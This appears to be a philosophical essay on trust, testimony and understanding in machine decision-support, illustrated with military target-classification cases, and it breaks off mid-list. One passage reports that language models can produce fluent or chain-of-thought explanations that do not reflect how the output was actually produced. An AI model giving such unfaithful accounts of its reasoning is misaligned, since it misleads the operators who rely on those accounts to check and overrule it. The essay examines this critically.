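# Understanding a machine recommendation and trusting it

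## What it is to trust a recommendation, to understand it and to judge it

A decision-support system is software that informs or proposes a decision that a person then formally makes. Doctors use such systems to read scans, banks use them to score loan applicants, and armed forces use them to plan operations and pick out targets. The system's output is a recommendation, meaning a proposed action or classification that someone is to act on. A person can accept a recommendation because its source is reliable, or also because they grasp why the system produced it and when an output of that kind would be wrong. Philosophers discuss beliefs that come from being told something under the heading of testimony, and the grasp of reasons under the heading of understanding. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have their own theory of when people trust automation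 and when they should.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems from the intricate decision trees of the 1970s to present systems, which learn patterns from large volumes of data. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals among the inputs of military systems. The operator is whoever receives the output and may accept, reject or question it, whether a weapon crew member, an analyst or a commander.

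### Two officers who say yes

Suppose an army's system analyzes drone footage, phone metadata and vehicle tracks, and recommends classing a walled compound at the edge of a town as a military store. The classification takes effect only if an officer approves it, and the compound then becomes a candidate for attack.

Captain Dorn approves. He has worked with the system for a year, its classifications have nearly always held up, and he sees nothing odd about this one.

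Captain Weir, who gets the same recommendation on another shift, also approves it. She knows that it is based mainly on lorries that arrive at night and leave within the hour, and that the system would not have proposed the classification without them. She also knows that no sensor has recorded the inside of the buildings and that the newest footage is nine days old. A bakery or food wholesaler would produce much the same traffic, so she checked the town's trade register for one and found none.

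The case is close to current practice. Wood and colleagues describe Gospel, an Israeli system that evaluates buildings, tunnels and other structures from drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Israel says that a human operator must approve any destructive action. A log of approvals would not distinguish Dorn from Weir, because they differ in what would have made them refuse. Dorn would have refused only on news that the system had started to make mistakes, while Weir would have refused if the building had turned out to be a bakery.

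### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude of readiness to rely on a source when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, whatever the attitude behind it. Lee and See draw this distinction in *Trust in automation*, the standard review in human factors. They borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a tool without trusting it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of a decision.

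Most philosophers understand trust more narrowly, as reliance plus some further factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how we react to being let down. We feel betrayed when a friend fails us, but only disappointed when an alarm clock does. On Baier's view, Dorn relies on the system but does not trust it. The less demanding human-factors sense is enough here, because nobody supposes that the classifier owes Dorn anything.

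Trust in a system is warranted when it results from the system's actual trustworthiness for the task and matches it. If Dorn trusted the system because the display looked expensive, his trust might still match the system's quality, but only by luck. Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Discrimination is the separate skill of telling the system's right recommendations from its wrong ones, case by case. If the system is right nine times in ten and Dorn expects exactly that, his calibration is perfect, but he can still approve ten compounds, one of them wrong, with no idea which one it is.

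Deference is accepting a claim or recommendation because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. Lange (2025) sets out a respectable defence of deference in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before arguing against it. The defence is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasons with its verdict will tend to lower your accuracy, so you should let the verdict replace them. Lange instead proposes that users treat the output as one weighty reason among their own. Jovchevski and colleagues are generally critical of deference, but they also grant that it can be rational where a system clearly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check. So it isn't foolish of Dorn to defer, but whether he has judged the recommendation is a separate question.

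### Explanation, understanding and judgment

An explanation is the text or display that comes with a recommendation to show why the system made it, and it may or may not produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts how Carl Hempel, the philosopher of science, worried that a poor explanation can resolve a questioner's perplexity and leave them satisfied. Conspiracy theories do this very well. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

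On one influential family of accounts, real understanding is a grasp of how one thing depends on another. I can know that it is raining by opening my eyes, without knowing why. To understand a recommendation is to grasp why the system made it, well enough to say how it would differ if the facts differed. Weir grasps that the output depends counterfactually on the lorries, meaning that a change in the input would have changed the output.

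To judge is to reach a decision by weighing the reasons oneself, so that one could have decided otherwise for a reason. A person can judge and still agree with the machine, as Weir did when she approved what the system proposed. Jovchevski and colleagues identify judgment by distinguishing first-order reasons, which bear on the case (the lorries, the missing bakery), from second-order reasons, which bear on the reliability of the source. Dorn has only second-order reasons. They argue that these are not enough to justify an approval in decisions about life and death, because a person is kept in the process so that someone treats the output as something that reasons could overturn.

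One could reply that a track record is a reason like any other, and that Dorn has weighed it. This is somewhat persuasive when the operator has no evidence beyond what the system already used, but much less so when the operator could check a trade register.

### How trust and understanding come apart

It is tempting to put trust and understanding on one scale, as if more of one meant less of the other. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025), a short philosophical essay, begins from that intuition. A doctor tells me that vaccines are safe and I believe her. Had I worked the matter out for myself, I would not have needed to trust her. The essay goes on to reject the intuition, and examples of all four combinations bear it out:

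- **Trust without understanding.** The patient who takes the doctor's word and could not say why vaccines are safe. Dorn belongs here.
- **Understanding without trust.** A loan officer knows that a scoring system learned from data with few gig workers in it. He can say exactly why it marks an applicant with irregular income as high-risk, and for that reason he sets the score aside.
- **Both.** A reader of Thucydides who comes to see why Sparta defeated Athens, and who has to take the historian's account seriously in order to see it.
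- **Neither.** A relief officer on her first night, with a score on the screen from a system she has never heard of.

Weir is in the same position as the reader of Thucydides. She has not counted the lorries herself, and her understanding depends on trusting that the tracks are accurate and the register is complete. Unlike Dorn, who trusts the final output, she trusts particular inputs, each of which she could question.

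### What there is to understand

"Understanding the AI" can mean at least three things, and a person may have any one of them without the others.

An engineer can know how the system works in general, what data its developers used and how often it errs, and still be unable to say why it flagged this compound. An analyst can know why the system flagged it, because the display shows that the lorry tracks were decisive, and know nothing about the system's design. A resident of the town who has never heard of the system may know the actual situation at the compound better than either of them, because he buys his bread there.

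The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on understanding reports a distinction that helps to keep these apart, the philosopher John Greco's distinction between the vehicle and the object of understanding. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge normally learns about the fuel. The gauge is the vehicle and the fuel is the object, though she can examine the gauge itself if she suspects that it sticks. A recommendation works like the gauge as long as all goes well. An officer who has to judge it must be able to switch her attention between the compound and the output, because what she knows about one affects what the other means for her decision. For example, the fact that the compound is a bakery matters because she knows that the output rests on night traffic. General knowledge of the system is less useful here, but it helps her anticipate where the system's evidence is likely to run out. The ICRC points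 out, for instance, that an enemy who changes tactics can quickly make training data unrepresentative.

### What a recommendation adds to a report of fact

"Lorries came on eleven nights out of fourteen" is a report, and it is true or false. "Class this compound as a military store" is a recommendation, which depends on a goal, presumably finding the enemy's supplies, and on a view of which errors are worse. It also depends on a cut-off for how much evidence is enough to apply the label. A low cut-off misses few stores but mislabels more bakeries as stores, and a high one does the reverse. Data alone can't determine where to set the cut-off, because that depends on how bad it is to strike a bakery compared with leaving a store alone. Two officers could therefore agree on every fact about the compound and still reasonably disagree about the label.

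An operator who defers to a recommendation takes on somebody's priorities along with their evidence, often without realising it. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistakes, but target nomination lets people offload the morally weighty part of the work. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, report that people over-rely more on aids that recommend specific actions than on aids that support analysis.

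### Automation bias

This over-reliance is called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can persist despite contradictory information. Mosier and colleagues, whose work on pilots shaped the concept, distinguished errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong cue, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no cue came. In their simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

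Automation bias requires that contrary evidence was within the operator's reach, a condition that casual use of the term tends to drop. If no trade register exists, Dorn may be wrong about the compound without being biased. If the register lists a bakery and he never opens it, he shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, a kind of negligence. If he reads the entry and approves anyway because the system is usually right, the bias is strong and amounts to deference. An officer whose superiors allow him only a few seconds per compound does not show automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues place the fault in how the army uses the system.

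To show that the strong form really occurs, Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for the system's. This improved the result 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times. The study did not control for the experts' confidence, so some of the 67 may have been sensible deference by people who doubted themselves. In reply, Jovchevski and colleagues return to the loan officer, who knows about the gap in the data, is unsure of his own assessment, and follows the score anyway. They argue that his lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. That seems right, though the example shows only that strong bias is possible,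 not how common it is.

### Fluent reasons, and the question they raise

In a decision tree, the path through the branches is the reason for the output, and an operator can read that path. A large language model, software that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, can give fluent reasons for any output, sound or unsound. Wood and colleagues note that vendors already advertise such models to armed forces for drafting briefings and narrative explanations. The defence contractor Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask in plain English for clarification of the system's output.

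An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the output, and a fluent explanation is no more likely to be faithful for being fluent. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) examine chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. This text can improve accuracy without truly recording how the model reached the answer, and users often see only a summary of it, which a smaller model may have written. Lack and colleagues argue that such text makes a system look as if it reasons, and so look like something one could sensibly defer to. Their paper is conceptual, and they call the evidence that this leads people to defer anecdotal. The worry about Weir does not depend on that claim. If she learned about the lorries from a paragraph that a language model wrote, and the paragraph is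 not faithful, she is in Dorn's position without knowing it.

For her approval to be a judgment, the officer needs some idea of what the recommendation depends on, what its evidence does not cover and what would change it. She does not need to understand everything about the system. Lee and See observe that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a complete understanding impractical, and no operator could meet a standard that required one. But she needs to know more than the track record. Even Lange, who would have users defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, makes exceptions when a case lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, or when the user has reasons that the recommendation plausibly does not reflect. The officer cannot apply either exception without this understanding.

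## Philosophical argument: what can be learned on another's word

If an officer needs to know what a recommendation depends on, the simplest remedy would be to add a few lines beneath it mentioning the lorries, the nine-day-old footage and the possibility of a bakery. Philosophers disagree about whether telling someone such things can give them understanding, or only more facts to accept on somebody's word. The doubt goes back to Plato. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, cites a passage in the *Theaetetus* about a jury persuaded by hearsay of something only an eyewitness could know. The jury reaches the right verdict but lacks *episteme*, which many translators render as "understanding".

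### How being told something gives knowledge

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, sets out a plausible principle for when people gain knowledge from being told something. When a speaker knows something and says it, the hearer comes to know it too if the hearer believes it because the speaker said it, has no evidence against it, and has good reasons to trust the speaker, or at least no reason for distrust.

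Philosophers disagree about the last clause. Reductionists think the hearer needs the good reasons, because testimony justifies a belief only through other sources, such as the hearer's own observation that speakers of this kind tend to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out, speakers lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly, so someone's word alone looks like a weak basis for belief. Non-reductionists count testimony as a basic source of justification, alongside perception and memory, and let the hearer believe a speaker unless something speaks against it. We usually check little of what we are told, which counts in their favour. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, retells the case of Jenny, a tourist who asks the first adult she sees in Chicago for the way to the Sears Tower. Most people would say she then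 knows the way. A reductionist can reply that Jenny already has plenty of evidence about how adults in city centres answer such questions.

In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Robert Audi, whom Boyd quotes, compares a hearer's background beliefs to a trap door that normally stands open and shuts only when something, such as apparent insincerity, triggers it. Elizabeth Fricker asks a little more of the hearer, who must keep evaluating the speaker throughout the exchange and watch for signs of untrustworthiness.

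Both pictures assume a speaker whose manner gives signs of whether to believe them. A classifier displays its right and wrong outputs in the same typeface, so a user can't tell them apart by how they are presented. Non-reductive theories also need a ground for their default in favour of speakers. Faulkner (2012), in *Précis of "Knowledge on Trust"*, reports that they find it in facts about the rationality of speakers and about what understanding involves. It is hard to see how this ground carries over to a classifier, so even a non-reductionist should want Captain Dorn to have positive evidence about the system. He has some, because its classifications have held up for a year, and on either theory he may well be justified in believing the latest one.

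### The child and the faulty wiring

In Duncan Pritchard's best-known example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and his father tells him. The boy believes his father, who knows what he is talking about, but the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire. On the usual reading, he knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

Linda Zagzebski and Alison Hills draw the general conclusion that a hearer has to work out for herself how the things she is told fit together. Zagzebski says that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, as when a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce it and hopes that the student will come to understand. Hills says that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to acquire understanding.

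Hazlett is not convinced that the case shows this much, because someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say, "I understand why it burned down, it was the wiring, but I don't get how the fire started." Malfatti (2019) gives a more deflating explanation in *On Understanding and Testimony*: a five-year-old does not know what "faulty wiring" means, so he has hardly received the information.

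Malfatti may be right about five-year-olds, but the example also works with an adult who knows what wiring is and thinks a fault in it only makes the lamps go out. He understands the words, but he still cannot say whether a circuit breaker would have saved the house. An officer who reads "classified on vehicle movements" and has no idea why vehicle movements should matter is in much the same position.

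### The case against passing understanding on

Hazlett collects five arguments for the view that testimony cannot pass on understanding as it passes on knowledge, and he rejects all of them. Three are fairly easy to answer. The first is that understanding is an intellectual achievement and taking someone's word is not. But if you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a scrap of it, you understand what happened without achieving anything, while following an expert's testimony can be hard work. The second is that no speaker can transmit the "a-ha" feeling. Hazlett answers that the feeling is an effect of understanding. A driver who realises that the parking brake is on has the feeling because he has understood why the car was lurching. The third is Plato's idea that understanding requires first-hand acquaintance, but we understand historical events that we never witnessed.

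The argument from ability is harder to dismiss. Its premises are that understanding consists in abilities, such as drawing the right conclusion about a similar case, and that nobody acquires an ability by being told something. Hazlett replies that the abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it, and that a single explanation can sometimes give someone an ability. For example, the chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done meat is by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle at the base of the thumb, which firms up as the thumb touches more of the fingers. A listener can do this on the first try. Even if Hazlett is right that the abilities result from understanding, an officer who cannot say what would change the output still shows that she has not understood it.

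The last argument is that testimony conveys propositions, whereas understanding involves grasping connections that a map or a model may capture better than a sentence. Hazlett thinks this argument relies on an overly simple model of testimony, in which a speaker asserts something and a hearer believes it. People also tell stories, show things and explain. Explaining why something happened takes more than asserting that it happened because of something else. It often takes comparisons, and questions from both sides. This is a good reply, but it gives little reason to hope that a line of text under a recommendation will be enough for understanding, because such a line is just such a simple assertion.

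### When telling can produce understanding

Boyd's answer to Zagzebski and Hills starts from the fact that some things are easy to understand. If someone tells you that you play the videogame Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square, you understand how to play as soon as you grasp the sentence. How easy something is also depends on the hearer. An experienced boxer who hears that beating a left-hander is like beating a right-hander, except that you counter their left, may need nothing further because she can fit the new information into connections she already grasps, whereas a novice who hears the same sentence has months of work ahead. Boyd assumes that the speaker understands the matter, and that the hearer considers the speaker trustworthy and has the background to interpret what he says. He concedes that being told presumably cannot always give a hearer understanding that is difficult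 for them.

Malfatti argues that to understand something is to fit it into what one already believes. The hearer must therefore be able to make sense of what she is told and find it credible given her other beliefs, and a good speaker adapts the explanation to those beliefs. Malfatti borrows a case in which an angel tells Newton that gravity is an effect of curved space-time. Newton believes the angel, but he lacks the mathematics to use the information, and it contradicts the rest of his physics. By contrast, a history teacher can say that if Louis XVI had been more flexible, France would probably be a parliamentary monarchy today. The students learn from this how much depended on the king's attitude, although the teacher never states it.

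An explanation can be intelligible and credible but still false. A beginner in astronomy who hears that planets seem to reverse because they move on small circles around larger ones may find that everything fits, yet gain only a sense of understanding. Malfatti hesitates to require that the explanation be true, because scientists also learn from models they know to be inaccurate. The ideal gas model, with its dimensionless molecules that never attract one another, describes no actual gas, yet it shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real ones.

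The speaker's understanding matters less than Boyd assumes. Malfatti imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that humans are warming the climate. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, masters the theory and teaches it as though she believed it. Malfatti argues that Lilith does not understand climate change, because she rejects the best account of it. Her students can still come to understand it. The case resembles one of Jennifer Lackey's, in which a creationist gives her pupils knowledge of evolution. Critics of Lackey's case reply that someone further back in the chain had the knowledge, and so did the climate scientists whose reports Lilith read.

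*Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (Greco 2018) attributes the whole puzzle to looking at single statements. Greco takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. A course of lectures is extended testimony, and it can convey this systematic knowledge even if one sentence cannot. Good teaching also trains students to find things out. On Greco's account, chemistry students run experiments to learn how to run them, not to learn the results, which they could look up.

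Lilith's case suggests that a source of understanding need not believe anything, so a machine could perhaps be one. But Lilith had mastered the theory, and her answers followed it. The text that accompanies a recommendation would have to follow the classifier's actual workings just as closely. It could simplify, as the ideal gas model does, if it were right about what the output depends on. It would also have to use terms the officer knows, and she would need to be able to ask what the recommendation would have been without the night traffic and get an answer. A program that has only learned what explanations sound like is not comparable to Lilith. And if developers have trained a classifier on data without knowing which patterns it uses, there may be nobody further back in the chain who understands its outputs.

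Boyd's boxer example shows that users need background knowledge to understand a recommendation from an explanation. "Lorries at night, gone within the hour" is enough for a logistics officer who knows how depots and bakeries work, but not for someone who has never thought about either. Greco's laboratory example suggests how an army could help trainees gain that knowledge before the decision, through exercises in which they change the inputs themselves and see what happens to the recommendation.

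### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski doubts that telling can pass on understanding, but she gives authorities a larger role in belief. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012) she adapts an idea Joseph Raz developed for political authority. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself, then the authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same, and that reason replaces my other reasons. Philosophers call this preemption.

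A worked example illustrates the argument for preemption. Suppose the system classifies 90 compounds in 100 correctly, Dorn alone would manage 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 compounds, with the system right on 27 of these and Dorn on 7. If he always follows the system, he scores 90. If he backs his own view in a random half of the disagreements, he scores 80. Captain Weir, however, can use her trade register to decide when to overrule the system. If the register exposes five of the system's ten errors and wrongly casts doubt on one correct classification, she scores 94. The argument for preemption therefore depends on people being unable to tell when to overrule the source. It would apply to Weir too if the developers had already fed the register into the system, because she would then be counting the same evidence twice.

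Arnon Keren reaches a related view by considering what trust is. He argues that trusting someone partly means seeing a reason not to take precautions in case they fail you. If he is right, Weir shows that she does not fully trust the classification when she opens the register. That seems correct, and it is not a criticism of her.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless. If an authority with an excellent record one day says something monstrous, a follower who has set her own reasons aside has nothing left to resist it with. Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with the rest of the evidence. Lange proposes something close to this for AI. A defender of preemption can reply that a monstrous claim shows the speaker is not an authority after all. But the follower can recognise the claim as monstrous only by using the reasons she was supposed to have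 set aside.

Raz partly anticipated this problem when he noted that a mistake can be clear without being large. If you add up whole numbers and a single decimal fraction and get a whole number, you know the sum is wrong without redoing it, but you can miss an error of several thousand. A follower could therefore keep a right to reject clear mistakes and still defer on the rest. This is of limited help in target classification. A follower would see the mistake if a hospital with a red cross on its roof were classified as a target, but could miss it if the building were a bakery that receives lorries at night.

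Christoph Jäger argues that preemption gets the purpose of authorities wrong. Malfatti cites him among those who hold that we may expect authorities to help us understand. Jäger thinks a good authority, like Socrates, leads people to see the reasons. A hearer who has replaced her own reasons with the authority's word has nothing to connect the reasons the authority offers to. Students have time to let an authority settle what they believe and study the reasons afterwards, but an officer needs the reasons before she approves the strike.

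### Whether a machine's output is testimony

So far the argument has treated the system as a kind of speaker. Hazlett's account of testimonial exchange gives a way to test this, though he does not discuss machines. On his account, the hearer's belief has to depend on how credible she takes the speaker to be. If someone asks her for the evidence, she may "pass the buck" by referring them to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if the claim turns out to be wrong.

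Dorn's belief meets the first condition, but so does a belief based on a thermometer. He can try to pass the buck to the system, which may hold the footage and the phone records. But Hazlett says we expect the buck to stop with someone who has the evidence, and perhaps nobody has looked at these records together. As for blame, Dorn could resent the developers or the officers who fielded the system, but they never said anything about this compound, and no person has vouched for this output.

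Standard theories therefore reserve testimony for people. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, by Freiman (2024), proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for output that has propositional content, is produced and delivered with no other human directly involved, and is perceived as similar to what a human would produce. A coloured outline on a map would probably fail the last condition, and a paragraph from a chatbot would pass. Because that condition depends on how people perceive the output, meeting it is no reason to believe the output. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AIs as testifiers, classes Freiman with those who revise the concept of testimony, and notes that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack.

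Later work supports both sides. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, describes cooperative speakers as people who care about getting things right for those they talk to, and it would be odd to describe a classifier this way. Petruzella (2026) observes that users check AI outputs for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them, as people do with testimony. He argues that it is then inconsistent to dismiss such outputs out of hand when they concern a system's inner states. He draws on Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, who tells you something, and a mere source, from which you infer something, as you infer a tree's age from its rings. His observation about practice is persuasive, but people also argue with satnavs, and that doesn't show that anyone vouches for the directions.

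If the output is only an instrument reading, the operator has no default right to believe it. She needs evidence that the instrument works in conditions like these. Such evidence can justify a good deal of reliance, as it does with altimeters. Treating the output as a reading doesn't prevent understanding either, since people can understand why a barometer falls. It makes a bigger difference to how we treat explanations. When a colleague says, "I flagged it because of the lorries," non-reductionists hold that we may believe him unless we have grounds for doubt. On this view, the same sentence from a machine is a reading from a second instrument, which someone has to test separately because a good record for the classifications is no evidence that the explanations are accurate.

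### Believing an expert and following one

The philosopher Matthew Bennett, who wrote about public health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes between believing what an expert says and following what an expert recommends. A virologist may convince me that a virus spreads mainly indoors. If she then advises me to miss my mother's funeral, her knowledge of viruses does not settle whether I should, because her advice also involves weighing the risk of infection against other things that matter to me. I need to think she is competent and honest to believe her, but to follow her recommendation I also need some reason to think it takes proper account of my interests.

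Dorn's year of experience mostly helps him decide what to believe. He has learned how often compounds that the system labelled as stores were stores, but not whether a cut-off that suited isolated depots in open country is right for a town, where more people live near any compound that is wrongly labelled. So having good reason to defer to the system about the facts doesn't by itself justify deferring to it about what to do.

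### Deferring on a moral question

A recommendation to use force settles some moral questions, and many philosophers think there is something wrong with accepting moral conclusions on another's word. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills is willing to grant that Eleanor knows it is wrong. But Eleanor does not understand why, so she can neither justify herself to others nor act for the reasons that make her action right. Similarly, if an officer approves a strike because the expected civilian deaths are rated acceptable on his screen, he cannot give the families of the dead any reason beyond the rating.

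Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony by pointing to ordinary advice. A person who knows he is too angry or too involved to see a situation clearly does well to ask someone else, and we think better of him for it. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues from risk. In his example, someone notices that he tends to support his country's wars and later decide he was mistaken, while a friend judged them correctly at the time. If he keeps trusting his own judgment, other people bear the risk of his being wrong, so Enoch concludes that he ought to defer to his friend.

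Enoch's argument clearly applies to officers who are frightened, exhausted or bent on revenge, but it depends on knowing that the other party is the better moral judge. We can learn this about a friend because we hear his reasons and later see that they were good. A developer who tests a system's moral ratings has to compare them with ratings that people supplied, so a high score means that the system agrees with those people, whether or not they are good moral judges. Enoch's reasoning still gives an officer grounds to heed a system's warning that a strike would be wrong, even if she cannot see why, since a needless delay is often less bad than a wrongful death. It gives her much weaker grounds for accepting the system's approval of a strike. The difference shrinks when her own troops are under fire and delay also kills.

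She can still defer to the system on the factual parts. She can accept its report that forty people sleep in the building and decide for herself whether that is too many, but only if the system reports the number separately instead of combining it into a single rating.

### Analysts and lawyers

Commanders already depend on people whose work they cannot check. A general who reads an intelligence assessment did not intercept the calls and could not redo the translation. When a military lawyer tells her that a target is lawful, she may not have the legal training to test the advice. Requiring people who use machines to understand the recommendations could therefore look like a double standard.

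John Hardwig gave the classic statement of this dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Either nobody knows the result, or people can know things by trusting others who have the evidence. Hardwig accepts the second option and concludes that refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational. He argues that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it.

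Hardwig's argument implies that it is unreasonable to require an officer to verify every input or follow the mathematics inside a classifier, since she doesn't check her analysts' work that way. But his chain of trust ends with people who have the evidence, and the officer can usually reach them or someone who speaks for them. She can ask the analyst how old the footage is, or ask the lawyer which fact would change the advice. The person answering has weighed the matter and may lose a career over it.

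Greco explains why such channels tend to be good. Professional rules, contracts and licensing push lawyers and doctors towards competence and honesty, even those who care little about truth for its own sake. Within such a cooperating community, a hearer can accept information with fairly little scrutiny, because somebody tested it before it entered the community. More scrutiny is needed where the parties do not share a purpose, as when a customer listens to a car salesman, to use Greco's example. An army that takes a vendor's word about a new system is in the customer's position, and it ought to apply that stricter scrutiny before any operator sees an output.

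An army could arrange much of this for machines as well. It could test the system independently under the conditions in which it will be used and name, for each type of output, a responsible officer whom operators can reach during a shift. Human advisers can also be unavailable or unreliable. The analyst may have gone home, and the lawyer may have learned to say what the general likes to hear. So the contrast between human and machine advice is real but not absolute. A commander who never asked her analysts what an assessment depended on would be deferring to them, much as Dorn defers to the system.

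## Philosophical argument: understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

When a commander asks what an assessment depended on, she wants to know which facts would have changed it if they had been different. The philosopher James Woodward built a general theory of explanation on questions of this kind. On his account, someone has explained why a thing happened when they can say what would have happened if the circumstances had been different.

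### Explaining as answering what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate the theory with a plant. Suppose its height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives, according to the formula

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are the growth that each unit of water and fertiliser adds, respectively, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula explains the plant's height, although not very deeply, if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with a little more water. It is far from a law of nature, since it may not hold for other plants and would fail for this one if someone poured a whole season's water on it on the last day.

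The prediction has to hold under what Hitchcock and Woodward call an intervention, in which someone changes the water and the change affects the plant's height only through the water. A gardener who damages the stem with a high-pressure hose has not intervened in this sense, because the damage also affects the height. A formula explains an outcome only if it would still hold under some interventions that change the outcome. Hitchcock and Woodward also want it to hold for all values close to the actual ones, not just at scattered points.

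Hitchcock and Woodward think an explanation is deeper when it covers more of the possible states of the object it explains, rather than more objects. Measuring depth by the number of objects a law covers is natural under older theories, such as Carl Hempel's, which required an explanation to cite a law. The two officers' knowledge differs in the same way. Captain Dorn knows how the system has performed on other compounds, while Captain Weir knows how its output on this compound would have differed if the lorries had not come.

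Formulas can also depend on conditions that they do not mention. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes. It works near the Earth's surface and fails on Mars. Someone who knew only the formula would not know this, because it has no term for the planet. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius and hold in both places. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that accounting for such conditions may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. A classifier can have the same weakness as Galileo's law. If the army bans daytime driving, every shop in town will take its deliveries at night, and a system with no input for the ban will rate all the shops as more suspicious.

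### A compound with three inputs

Suppose Weir now receives a recommendation about a second compound from a system that adds up points (the numbers here are invented). An entry in a database of military sites that labels the compound a store adds 0.50, night traffic adds 0.15, and radio emissions add 0.15. The system recommends classing a compound as a store if its score reaches 0.60, and this one scores 0.80.

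| Evidence removed | Score | Threshold of 0.60 | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Database label | 0.30 | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Night traffic | 0.65 | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Radio emissions | 0.65 | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Traffic and radio | 0.50 | Not recommended | Not recommended |

At the threshold of 0.60, the machine would not make the recommendation without the label. It would still make it if either of the other two inputs were removed, but not if both were. A display that listed all three inputs as reasons would be accurate, but a reader who concluded that the recommendation depended on each of them would be wrong about the two other than the label.

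Now suppose that the label is seven years old. Its age now matters most, because the other inputs cannot reach 0.60 without the label. Weir can work out how far she can discount the label before the recommendation fails. The traffic and the radio emissions contribute 0.30, so the label must contribute at least another 0.30. If she thinks its age should reduce its weight by more than two fifths, she should reject the recommendation.

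Weir should also test the other two inputs together, because a food wholesaler whose drivers carry radios would account for both the traffic and the emissions. If she finds that such a firm uses the compound, she should discount both inputs, which leaves a score of 0.50. The system does not make this correction, because a wholesaler that had moved into a disused depot would produce the same three inputs as a working store, and so the same score of 0.80. The formula shows how the score depends on the inputs, but Weir has to use what she knows about depots and wholesalers to judge how strong the inputs are as evidence.

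Whoever sets the threshold chooses which errors to risk. At 0.50, the label would be enough on its own, and the system would recommend a depot that the enemy had abandoned years ago. A threshold of 0.60 requires the label and at least one other input. A threshold of 0.70 requires all three inputs, so losing any one of them reverses the result even though nothing about the compound has changed.

The score of 0.80 is a sum of points, not an 80% chance that the compound is a store. To turn it into a probability, the developers would have to find out what fraction of compounds with that score had been stores under similar conditions.

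### Six abilities

Alison Hills lists what a person can do if they understand why something is so. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes the list, which has six abilities. In Hills's notation, p is the thing to be understood and q is the reason for it. Here p is that the system recommended classing the compound as a store, and q is that the label, traffic and radio emissions together took the score past 0.60. If Weir understands why p, she believes both and can, in the right sort of circumstances, do the following:

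1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. An analyst tells her that an old label supplied most of the score, and she sees how that led to the recommendation.
2. Explain why p in her own words. She can tell her commander over the phone, with no screen to read from.
3. Conclude that p from the information that q. If she sees the three inputs and the output is hidden, she predicts the recommendation.
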